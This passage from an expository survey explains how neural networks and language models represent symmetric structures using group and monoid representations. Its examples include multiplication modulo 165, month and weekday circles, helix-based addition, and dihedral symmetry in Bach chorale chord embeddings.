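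The plane thus encodes the remainder after division by 5, with all multiples of 5 at the centre. The numbers 2, 7 and 12 share a point because they have the same remainder. To pick out 12, a network also needs a feature for multiples of 3. Another irrep provides this with a single number, 0 for multiples of 3 and 1 for everything else. It respects multiplication because a product is a multiple of 3 exactly when at least one factor is. The irreps of this monoid therefore include yes-or-no features with one direction each, as well as planes that encode angles.

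Unlike in a group, the characters of different irreps are not always orthogonal. For example, the constant function 1 and the function that is 1 on non-multiples of 3 and 0 on multiples of 3 are characters of different irreps, but they are not orthogonal because both equal 1 at ten residues. This makes it harder to measure how much of each irrep a signal contains.

### A transformer that multiplies modulo 165

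Nguyen left out zero, the only number without an inverse modulo a prime, and found a few strong frequencies for each of ten primes from 59 to 113. Chen, Hasan and colleagues included every residue in *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026). They trained one-layer transformers, of the design used by Nanda and colleagues, on 30 per cent of the multiplication table. The moduli were 113, 143 (11 × 13), 154 (2 × 7 × 11) and 165 (3 × 5 × 11), and they analysed 165 most closely.

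The residues modulo 165 form eight layers. Chen and colleagues sorted the embedding table by layer, arranged each layer by powers of its generators, and took the Fourier transform of each layer separately. They then tested whether the network scores an answer c by the character of abc♯, where c♯ is the local inverse of c.

| Factor shared with 165 | Residues | Identity | Main frequencies | Share of embedding's Fourier energy | Variance in scores explained |
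|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 111 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 121 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 45 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | 66 | – | – | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | 55 | – | – | 99.4% |
| 165 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |

The embedding results are strong for the three largest layers, where a small fraction of the frequencies holds nearly all the energy. They are less informative for the layer of eight, because the main frequencies there make up more than half of those available.

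Suppose we apply the scoring rule modulo 15 in the plane described above, and the product is 12. The candidate 12 has local inverse 3, and 12 × 3 gives the local identity, 6, so it scores cos 0° = 1. The candidate 3 has local inverse 12, and 12 × 12 gives 9, which is half a turn away, so it scores −1. The candidates 6 and 9 each score 0.

In the trained network, this rule fits worst in the layer of 80, which is an ordinary group where every element has an inverse. Missing inverses therefore cannot be the only reason for the unexplained variance. Chen and colleagues suggest that nonlinear scaling or corrections for particular layers may contribute. The fits cover only candidates in the correct layer, so they don't test how the network rejects candidates from other layers.

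### How the network tells the layers apart

Chen and colleagues propose that attention first routes the product to a subspace for its layer, and the network then compares the candidates there. In one of the four attention heads, the attention from the equals sign to a is roughly constant over blocks of inputs that match pairs of layers, a pattern that recurred across random seeds. This head also writes to very few directions, with 8 of its 32 singular values accounting for more than 99.9 per cent of the total variance. Attention in the other three heads varies more finely within the blocks.

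These patterns show that information about layers is present, but the task does not require routing by attention. Chen and colleagues also trained a network without attention, which generalised faster and performed equally well.

The layers also cannot have entirely separate subspaces. The main frequencies of the five layers analysed would need about 28 separate dimensions, but about ten hold 95 per cent of the variance in the embedding table. Chen and colleagues accept that the subspaces overlap, and found that layers share frequencies. For example, one of the embedding's 128 dimensions uses the same frequencies of the modulo-11 factor for multiples of 3 and for multiples of 5.

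The irreps of the whole monoid predict this sharing. A wave in the remainder modulo 11 is a single irrep that appears in all four layers whose members are not multiples of 11. The network may therefore handle the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11 separately, with a signal to mark each remainder that equals zero, instead of choosing among eight subspaces. Removing one modulo-11 plane would test this, since it should lower accuracy in all four layers at once.

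Chen and colleagues ran no ablations and call their evidence "only correlational". They also did not work out how the ReLU neurons combine a and b. The results support the descriptive claim for a monoid but do not test the computational claim.

### Repeated prime factors

All four moduli are square-free, meaning that none is divisible by the square of a prime. About 61 per cent of whole numbers are square-free. For other moduli, some layers are not groups, so the account of Chen and colleagues does not apply.

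Multiplication modulo 4 is the smallest example in which a layer has no identity of its own. The layers are {1, 3}, {2} and {0}, and the middle one lacks an identity because 2 × 2 = 0. By the theorem in Ganyushkin and colleagues, such a layer contributes no irreps. Every irrep takes the same value at 2 and 0. Because the multiplication is commutative, each complex irrep assigns a single number χ(a) to each residue a. If χ(0) = 0, then χ(2)² = χ(0) = 0, so χ(2) = 0. If χ(0) is not zero, then χ(0)χ(a) = χ(0) implies that χ(a) = 1 for every a.

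A larger representation can separate them. Let 1 and 3 act as the identity, 0 as the zero matrix, and 2 as

N = (0 1; 0 0).

N is nonzero, but N² = 0. N sends the second axis of the plane to the first, and the first to zero. The first axis is the only invariant line, so the plane is neither an irrep nor a direct sum of two invariant lines. Maschke's theorem rules out this situation for finite groups, but it does not cover monoids.

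Repeated factors cause no such difficulty when every step is reversible. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number x is followed by ax + c modulo m, with a and c unknown. All their test sequences used multipliers with inverses. For m = 2048, which is 2¹¹, the embedding's first principal component separated odd from even numbers, and the next two sorted numbers by their remainder modulo 4. Further components sorted them by their remainders modulo higher powers of 2, so the network in effect represented binary digits.

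These digits match irreps, although Tao and colleagues did not describe them that way. The maps x → ax + c with odd a form a group, under which the functions on the 2048 numbers split into the constants and eleven other irreps, with dimensions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1024. Each binary digit, written as +1 or −1, lies in a different one of these eleven irreps.

Tao and colleagues also ran the kind of intervention that the multiplication study lacks. In a network trained on many moduli, they replaced one attention head's output with its average. For the modulus 2352 (2⁴ × 3 × 7²), doing this to a head that grouped numbers by their remainder modulo 14 destroyed the network's ability to predict the base-7 digits, while its accuracy on the other digits stayed above chance. The network therefore uses these groupings, at least when the steps lose no information.

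### Products that matrices cannot represent

Matrix multiplication is associative, so any representation by matrices gives (uv)w and u(vw) the same matrix, even when the two products differ. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026), in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, trained networks on both associative and non-associative products. Their main experiments used the 49 pairs of numbers modulo 7, with many different multiplication rules. The networks learned fastest when the product was associative and commutative but had no identity. A missing identity therefore doesn't hinder learning, and may even help.

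To look for structure in the features, Notsawo and colleagues fitted a single bilinear map that predicts the network's features for uv from its features for u and v. The fit improved sharply when the network began to generalise. However, they ran this test on complex numbers modulo 7. Because −1 has no square root among the integers modulo 7, every nonzero element has an inverse, and the 48 nonzero elements form a cyclic group. The result is therefore close to the group experiments and provides little evidence about multiplication where some nonzero elements lack inverses.

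### Symmetries of an endless tiling

In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the symmetries of a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles. These symmetries form an infinite Coxeter group, a type of group built from reflections. Three reflections, a₁, a₂ and a₃, generate all the symmetries, so each one can be written as a word in these three letters. Different words can describe the same symmetry, as a₁a₂a₁ and a₂a₁a₂ do.

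The network's task was to find the letters that can begin a shortest word for a given symmetry (the left descent set) or those that can end one (the right descent set). It did not have to multiply symmetries. For a₁a₂a₁, both sets are {a₁, a₂}. Grigsby and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with four attention heads. Their best data set had one standard shortest word for each of the 1,998 symmetries that need between 1 and 36 letters, and they trained on 30 per cent of these words.

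Test accuracy was close to 100 per cent on both tasks, but most test words had already appeared with labels at the start of longer training words, because the network received a label after every letter. Only 2 per cent of the test examples for the left descent task were new. Other splits raised this share to 12.4 and 16.3 per cent, and accuracy on the new examples was 99.3 and 100 per cent. On words with random letters, errors began to increase at the fifth letter, so the network had not learned a method for arbitrary words.

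In the left descent task, the final position gave 44 to 51 per cent of its attention to the first six letters of 36-letter words, compared with 17 per cent under uniform attention. Grigsby and colleagues then proved that the first six letters of a standard word always determine its left descent set. Networks trained with only the first five letters visible were still almost perfectly accurate, but hiding those five letters reduced test accuracy to below 70 per cent.

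For right descents, attention favoured every second letter, which led to another proof. The second-to-last letter of a shortest word is in the right descent set exactly when some letter reappears two places later, at a position with the same parity as the word's length.

Grigsby and colleagues did not look for irreps, and there is little reason to expect them when a short stretch of letters is enough to determine the answer. A known finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can also compute descent sets, but nobody has yet found it in the network. Grigsby and colleagues found useful patterns in attention but did not establish that the network uses either algorithm.

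An infinite group can still be suitable for irreps. The group of rotations in space is infinite, and its irreps can be listed as l = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The tiling's group differs because it contains translations, and repeating a translation never leads back to the starting point. An irrep can turn a plane by any angle θ for each step of a translation, so the possible frequencies form a continuous range, and a researcher can't list them all before training.

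Translations also have a representation that irreps leave out. A network can store a position x as a plain coordinate, next to a constant 1. Moving n steps then multiplies the pair (x, 1) by

(1 n; 0 1),

which is the identity plus n times the matrix N from multiplication modulo 4. As before, there is one invariant line and no second one to complete the split. Lost information and unbounded movement therefore both call for representations that don't break down into irreps. In the second case the missing structure is very simple, a number that increases along a straight line, and a search for irreps alone would overlook it.

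## Months, weekdays and numbers in language models

Language models are trained on ordinary text rather than on a multiplication table for the months, so any symmetry has to come from the text. Several models still place the months on a circle in calendar order, as the irreps of C₁₂ would suggest. The statistics of text explain these circles well, which supports the descriptive claim. The computational claim has weaker support, because the model analyzed in most detail answers questions about months by adding decimal numbers. It also uses circles for this addition, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12.

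### Circles in an autoencoder's dictionary

In work first posted in 2024, Engels and colleagues found circles without searching for months in particular. They used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two language models with public weights. If a model stores the month as a point on a circle, the sparsity penalty favours an autoencoder with many directions spread around the circle, only a few of them active at a time. A few directions that span the plane could also describe the points, but several of them would be active for almost every month. When many directions are spread around the circle, neighbouring ones point almost the same way. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the autoencoders' directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes.

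Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, one represented the days of the week, another the months and a third the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The full shape is closer to a cone, because another principal component measures how strongly the feature is active, and the circle grows as the feature becomes more active.

Three clear cases in 1,000 groups are weak evidence for the general claim. Engels and colleagues do not know whether multi-dimensional features are rare, whether their method misses most of them, or whether some of the other groups have unrecognised structure.

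### Two meanings of "irreducible"

A statistical definition of irreducibility guided this search. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split its coordinates into two sets, a and b, such that either a and b are statistically independent or b is exactly zero for some fraction of the inputs. In the second case, the feature is a mixture of two distributions that do not overlap. The latitude and longitude of places might meet the first condition, and a separate direction for each breed of dog meets the second. If no choice of axes meets either condition, the feature is irreducible.

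This definition uses probabilities instead of the transformations used in the group-theoretic one. The circular feature traced by a point moving steadily around a circle is irreducible under both definitions, because the point's two coordinates depend on each other and no direction in the plane stays fixed under every rotation.

The statistical and irrep definitions of a feature give different results for a circular Gaussian cloud of points in a plane. The cloud's two coordinates are independent, so the statistical definition splits it into two features. Rotations preserve the cloud, but no line stays the same under every rotation, so the plane is a single irrep and counts as one feature.

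Group theory can also give a higher count of features than statistics does. Suppose a network stores the time of year, as an angle θ, in the four numbers cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. Rotations act separately on the first pair and the second, so there are two irreps. Statistically there is only one feature, because θ determines all four numbers and no choice of axes makes any of them independent of the rest. The months in language models resemble this case.

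The statistical definition, taken literally, would reject any feature with only twelve values. If the months are equally common, a line through two of the twelve points contains a sixth of the data, which makes the feature a mixture. In practice, Engels and colleagues use two scores. One is the minimum mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, which was 0.95 bits for the days of the week. The other is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line, which was 47.5 per cent for the days. When they combined the scores, the days ranked 9th among the 1,000 groups, the years 15th and the months 28th.

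### Why twelve months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circles with word embeddings. These older models give each word one vector and learn only from how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j close together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of the single words. The relevant table has the entries

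Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which are positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Training such a model approximately finds the strongest eigenvectors of M. Each coordinate of a word's vector is its entry in one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's size.

Karkada and colleagues assume that Mᵢⱼ for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March have the same entry as October and December. Like the table of similarities between hours, this table cannot mix different irreps.

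We can check this directly. Let m(d) be the entry for two months that are d apart, where m(d) = m(12 − d), and apply the table to the wave cos(30kj°). The i-th entry of the result is the sum over d from 0 to 11 of

m(d) cos(30k(i − d)°) = m(d) cos(30kd°) cos(30ki°) + m(d) sin(30kd°) sin(30ki°).

The sine terms for d and 12 − d cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

λₖ = Σ m(d) cos(30kd°).

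The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. For k from 1 to 5, and a positive λₖ, month i therefore has the coordinates

√(λₖ/6) × (cos(30ki°), sin(30ki°)),

and for k = 1 the twelve months lie in order on a circle.

Symmetry determines the planes but not how much variance each one carries. Suppose, for example, that m(0) = 1 and that m halves with each extra month of separation. The eigenvalues are then 1.98, 0.98, 0.61, 0.42 and 0.36 for k = 1 to 5, and 0.33 for the alternating function. Once we subtract the average vector, the k = 1 plane accounts for 44 per cent of the variance and the k = 2 plane for 22 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components shows a circle because nearby months share more contexts than distant ones, which gives the slowest wave, k = 1, the largest of these eigenvalues.

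### What survives when the data change

Karkada and colleagues tested the assumption on English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words and a vocabulary of 25,000. The entries for pairs of months did depend mainly on the interval between them, and fell off roughly exponentially as it grew. The embeddings formed the predicted circle, and the k = 2 wave bent it into a saddle. They left out "May" when they computed the principal components because it is also a verb.

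The language model Gemma 2 2B had similar geometry. When Karkada and colleagues gave it only the name of a month, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. When the name followed the words "The month of the year is", "May" moved closer to the circle from layer to layer.

In another test, Karkada and colleagues overwrote the entries for all pairs of months with the value for unrelated words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors nearly matched the removed statistics. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs near "December" more often than near "August". A table of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, while the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

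This is because the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary. The corresponding eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries. The symmetry therefore comes from the effect of the seasons on text in general, and the month names are only twelve of the affected words.

Historical years show that waves can appear without a cyclic group, so sine waves in a plot are not sufficient evidence that a network represents a group of rotations. The embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 form an open curve whose components are also waves, with kinks at the two world wars. Shifting the years along is not a group action on this list, because the list has no year after the last one. If co-occurrence depends only on the distance between years, the list has one exact symmetry, which is reversing its order. The irreps of that two-element group are one-dimensional,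 so this symmetry implies only that each component is symmetric or antisymmetric about the middle year. The wave shape comes from how co-occurrence declines with distance.

### Moving a month to another place on its circle

A language model can have the geometry of days, months or numbers without being able to compute with it. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, which is close to guessing. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) finds that the geometry of months and numbers in the language model OLMo-2-7B forms long before the model can step through them. The circles in word embeddings cannot exist to support calendar arithmetic either, because word embeddings do no such arithmetic.

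Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did better on the same questions, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues used these models to test whether the circles affect the answers. They located the circle in the activations at the word for the day or month and moved the point on it to the position of a different day or month. They also replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts, so that no other copy of the information could affect the answer.

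In early layers, moving the point to another day or month changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about that day or month. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions that no real day occupies, at many angles and distances from the centre. The angle largely determined the model's answer. The plane from the autoencoder worked nearly as well as a circle fitted to the task. After the intervention at layer 8, the new answer's logit exceeded the old one's by 2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and by 2.58 with the fitted circle.

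Engels and colleagues conclude that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Their experiments show that the models read the month from its position on the circle, but not that they add six months by rotating the circle through 180 degrees. If a model used the circle only to look up that August is month 8, moving the point from August to May would change the answer in the same way.

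### Between Monday and Tuesday

A circle for the days of the week could represent C₇, which acts on seven points and gives no meaning to the space between them, or the group of all rotations, under which every point in between would also have a meaning, such as a time late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for the second in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that a language model's answers change smoothly as one moves its activations along a curve through the seven days.

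In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that weekdays are represented as seven separate states. They moved activations around the weekday circle in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each day and large between days, so the output changed in steps. The change was smooth only when they intervened close to the output, where few layers remain to amplify differences.

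They also reproduced the shifts for early and late times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

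Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle instead of along it, so they did not fill the gaps between the weekdays either.

Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers do not fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others, and that a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. For the days of the week, though, C₇ fits the evidence better than the group of all rotations. A lookup would also need only seven separate states.

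### Numbers as a line and several circles

Plain arithmetic is a more promising place to look for addition by rotation in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters as they added two numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activations for a number a using nine functions: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and they call this combination of a line and four circles a generalised helix.

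All four periods divide 100, so the circles are irreps of C₁₀₀, the group of addition modulo 100. The period-2 wave is the one-dimensional alternating irrep. Irreps don't include the term a, which is a plain coordinate like the one for translations.

Kantamneni and Tegmark compared these parts by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted activations for the right number, and measured how much the logit for the right answer rose.

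| Activations inserted for the first number | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| the actual vector | 8.34 |
| the fitted line and circles | 7.21 |
| the fitted circles only | 6.83 |
| the main principal components | 6.13 |
| a fitted polynomial | 3.09 |

The circles alone recover most of the effect, so GPT-J relies on the irreps much more than on the line. GPT-J could in principle add two positions on the line, but Kantamneni and Tegmark give preliminary evidence that noise would make this much less accurate. The principal components did better than the helix for multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5, so GPT-J's representations of numbers probably have other structure that those tasks use.

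Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm known from small networks. In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Patching supports this sequence of stages. However, a model that stores sums in the same form as other numbers would have a helix for a + b regardless of how it added them. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the sines and cosines of a and b. They also found that the helix for a + b mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models.

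### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate August around the calendar circle, where adding six months is a turn of 180 degrees, from August at 240 degrees to February at 60 degrees.

With offsets of up to 24 months, the model was always right when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of the time when the sum was larger. If the model added by rotation, going past December should be no harder than any other move, because a rotation has no starting point. The errors are suggestive evidence against rotation at best, because larger sums also tend to involve larger offsets, and Llama 3 8B made just one mistake on the differently worded questions of Engels and colleagues.

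Patching is a more direct test. Feucht and colleagues trained a method to find small subspaces at the last position of the prompt where they could replace the month, the offset or the result separately. They could change the month and the offset independently before the layer 18 MLP, and replace the result after it.

They then swapped results between tasks. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", while inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14. Across all the month questions, insertion into an addition problem produced the expected sum in over 60 per cent of cases and never the name of a month. The sums 9 and 21 gave different outputs, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle with twelve places.

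The 60 per cent includes cases where the model output 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds in calendar questions, where it never needs them. The circles they found have periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so 14 and 114 fall on the same point of each circle. The two numbers are the same element of C₁₀₀, so one would expect this kind of mistake from a model that stores the sum in that group's irreps.

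### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18. Each neuron follows one of the six periods and writes to the plane with the same period. The table gives the model's accuracy for offsets up to one full cycle, with these neurons removed or with only these kept in that layer's MLP.

| Task | Unaltered | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
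|---|---|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Llama's MLP neurons do the multiplication that the Clock algorithm needs. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one sum through a smooth variant of ReLU and multiplies the result by the other sum. On the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends on the starting point and one that depends on the offset. The other neurons mix the starting point and the offset. Within each plane, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the answer. For example, four hours after 18:00 is 22:00, so the arrows in the planes with periods 5 and 10 both point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5 or 10.

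Two of the neurons have period 2. Removing only these two made the model favour answers next to the correct one, with the wrong parity. The one-dimensional irrep of period 2 thus separates odd sums from even ones, as expected.

Feucht and colleagues also fitted circles using only addition problems, then set them to a new sum in questions about months, days and hours. On average, the answers changed to match the new sum. But this required enlarging the circles tenfold, and the intervention failed on some prompts, so later layers probably also use other information.

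These experiments support the computational claim for the circles of the decimal system and fill in part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, but they count against the claim for the calendar circle. That circle is clearly present at the word "August", but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find one for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had computed the sum. This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the month at its own word, before the addition. The model reads the month from a calendar circle, adds using other circles, and then represents the answer on a calendar circle again.

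The account is least consistent for weekdays. Feucht and colleagues had to number Monday as 5 in one experiment and Saturday as 0 in another to make their predictions work, and they do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards. They also did not work out how the model converts 14 to February, the only step that requires arithmetic modulo 12.

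## Musical chords and stars: irreps beyond the circle

Karkada and colleagues showed that the months form a circle because their co-occurrence in text depends mainly on the interval between them. Other families of words may have larger symmetry groups, including groups in which the order of the transformations matters. Storan and colleagues prove what any such group implies for word embeddings. They test the result on the chords in Bach's chorales and on stars and constellations. The evidence from both tests concerns the descriptive claim.

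### From co-occurrence to matrix entries

The theorem starts from the same co-occurrence table M as the calculation for months, whose strongest eigenvectors give the coordinates of the word vectors. Suppose that a group acts on a family of n words, that exactly one group element takes any given word to any other, and that

M(gx, gy) = M(x, y)

for every group element g and all words x and y. If we choose one word as a starting point, we can label each word by the group element that leads to it. The entry for the words g and h is then C(g⁻¹h), where the function C depends only on the step from one word to the other.

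Let ρ be an irrep of dimension d. The theorem says that the vector for the word g has coordinates

√(λₛd/n) ρ(g)ₐₛ,

where ρ(g)ₐₛ is the entry in row a and column s of the matrix ρ(g). The weight λₛ comes from the text. It is an eigenvalue of the d-by-d matrix that results from adding up C(k)ρ(k) over all group elements k, and the formula assumes coordinates in which this matrix is diagonal. An embedding with few dimensions keeps only the coordinates with the largest positive weights.

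The proof is short. If u is an eigenvector of that matrix with eigenvalue λ, applying the table M to the function ρ(h)u gives

Σ C(g⁻¹h)ρ(h)u = ρ(g) Σ C(k)ρ(k)u = λρ(g)u,

where the first sum runs over h, the second runs over k, and h = gk.

The weight is the same for every row a, so the d entries of a column enter the embedding with equal strength. Each column corresponds to one copy of the irrep in the regular representation. The group therefore determines which irreps are available and how many dimensions each copy has, while the strength of each copy depends on the text.

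Storan and colleagues first checked the theorem on the months, using 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average cosine between the predicted and actual positions in the first two planes was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months' labels. They discarded about five-sixths of the occurrences of "may", which were mostly the verb. Without this step the cosine was 0.90.

### Twenty-four chords

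A triad is a chord of three notes. A major triad consists of a root and the notes 4 and 7 semitones above it, and a minor triad of a root and the notes 3 and 7 semitones above it. If we number the twelve notes from C = 0 to B = 11, C major is {0, 4, 7}. There are twelve triads of each kind.

*Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups* (Crans, Fiore and Satyendra, 2007) describes two operations that composers have long applied to melodies. Transposition moves every note x to x + n, and inversion moves it to n − x, both modulo 12. Inversion with n = 0 turns C major into {0, 8, 5}, which is F minor. The twelve transpositions and twelve inversions are the rotations and reflections of a clock face, so they form a dihedral group of 24 elements. The order of operations matters. Moving C up a semitone and then inverting with n = 0 gives B, while inverting first gives C sharp. Exactly one element of the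 group takes any triad to any other, as the theorem requires.

This group has four one-dimensional irreps and five two-dimensional ones, so its regular representation has 4 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 24 dimensions. In plane h, transposition by one semitone is a rotation by 30h degrees, and inversions are reflections.

The plane h = 5 contains the circle of fifths, a diagram musicians use to show which chords and keys are closely related. Each semitone turns this plane by 150 degrees, so a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it by 7 × 150 = 1050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns. Neighbouring major chords on the circle are therefore a fifth apart (C, G, D, A and so on). In the plane h = 1, neighbours would be a semitone apart. The group allows both circles, but h = 5 is stronger in tonal music because chords a fifth apart often occur together.

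The minor chords form a second circle in the same plane. If the major chord m semitones above C is at 150m + φ degrees, the minor chord produced by inverting C major with n = m is at 150m − φ degrees. The angle φ depends on the music. If φ were 120 degrees, C major would coincide with A minor, with which it shares two notes. In the chorales, the two circles interleave.

### How symmetric the chorales are

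Storan and colleagues extracted 24,374 chords from 371 chorales and counted how often triads occurred within three chords of each other. To test a proposed symmetry, they averaged each set of entries in M that the symmetry would make equal and measured how much of the variance in M these averages explained.

| Assumed symmetry | Free numbers | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 300 | 1 |
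| transposition | 26 | 0.830 |
| transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| transposition, with each major chord merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| P, L and R operations | 19 | 0.442 |

None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 0.822.

The P, L and R operations in the last row are a useful control. Each changes one note of a triad, and they turn C major into C minor, E minor and A minor. Crans and colleagues show that they also generate a dihedral group of 24 elements in which exactly one element links any two triads. This group has the same irreps and leaves the same number of free numbers, but it moves major and minor chords in opposite directions. Applying R and then L takes C major to F major but A minor to E minor. Symmetry under this group would therefore require C major and A minor to occur together as often as F major and E minor, which have no notes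 in common. The poor fit shows that a researcher has to specify how the group acts on the words as well as the abstract group itself.

Comparing the full group with transposition alone shows how much the noncommutative part contributes. Under transposition alone, seven of the 26 numbers describe pairs of major chords, seven describe pairs of minor chords, and twelve describe mixed pairs. Inversion also requires two minor chords to occur together as often as two major chords the same interval apart, which removes seven numbers. This lowers R² by only 0.008, so the requirement holds well in Bach. But transposition alone, which forms a cyclic group, already implies the circle of fifths. For the embedding, inversion adds only that the major and minor circles have the same radius, so the chords are a genuine but narrow test of a noncommutative symmetry.

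### Predicted and trained chord embeddings

The three strongest planes of the chorale embedding matched the irreps h = 5, 2 and 3, with average cosines of 0.98, 0.94 and 0.80 between predicted and actual positions. Random relabelling gave about 0.40 for the strongest plane. Storan and colleagues computed these embeddings from the eigenvectors of M rather than training them, and took φ and the radii from the averaged version of the same table. The cosines therefore measure how little the averaging changes the eigenvectors.

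A stricter test is to predict the embeddings of chorales left out of the fit. The table averaged under transposition and inversion reached a cosine of 0.892 when fit on 12 chorales, while the raw table needed about 50 to do as well. When fit on half of all the chorales, the raw table was slightly better. The symmetry is therefore a good approximation that reduces the data needed, but it leaves out some of the structure in the chorales.

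In *Chord Embeddings*, Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues (2021) had already found the circle of fifths in trained embeddings of major, minor and two kinds of seventh chords, using 88,874 songs from a guitar website. In *JamBot*, Brunner, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the next chord in songs in all keys, and its embedding of the major chords formed the circle. When they changed the symmetry of the data by shifting every song to the same key, the circle disappeared. The theorem would suggest this result, but the shift also made many chords too rare for the network's vocabulary of 50.

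Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026), in *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, made the data more symmetric by copying every chord sequence into all twelve keys. The mismatch between the embedding and its transposed version fell from 0.464 to 0.074 for Beethoven's piano sonatas and from 0.622 to 0.180 for Beatles songs. They point out that the copying partly guarantees this result. Shuffling the chords within each Beethoven sequence preserved their order around the circle, so the circle depends more on which chords occur together than on which comes first.

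Both experiments changed the symmetry and measured the effect on the geometry, which supports the descriptive claim more directly than a good fit does. Neither tests whether a network computes with the circle. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues moved chord vectors from one key towards another. The nearest chord then belonged to the new key in 63 per cent of cases when Beethoven's music was copied into all keys, and in 38 per cent without the copies. But the researchers measured only distances between embedding vectors, not the output of a network that used them.

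Storan and colleagues also looked for the circle of fifths in ChordBERT, a small transformer that predicts missing chords. As He, Smirnov and Li (2026) explain in *Modeling Stylistic Co-evolution in Symbolic Music Heritage Collections*, ChordBERT's largest source of training data was a collection of about 680,000 chord progressions, mostly from popular music. Storan and colleagues ran the chorales through ChordBERT and averaged the third-layer activations for each triad. The circle appeared there too, with a cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for relabelled chords.

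They chose this layer because its first two components matched the h = 5 irrep unusually well. They also estimated C from the activations, so the result shows that the activations are nearly symmetric but not that the training data's statistics predict them. Some of the structure may come from the chorales, since each activation can include information about neighbouring chords in the input. Running the same test on an untrained copy of ChordBERT would show how much of it does.

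### A map of the night sky

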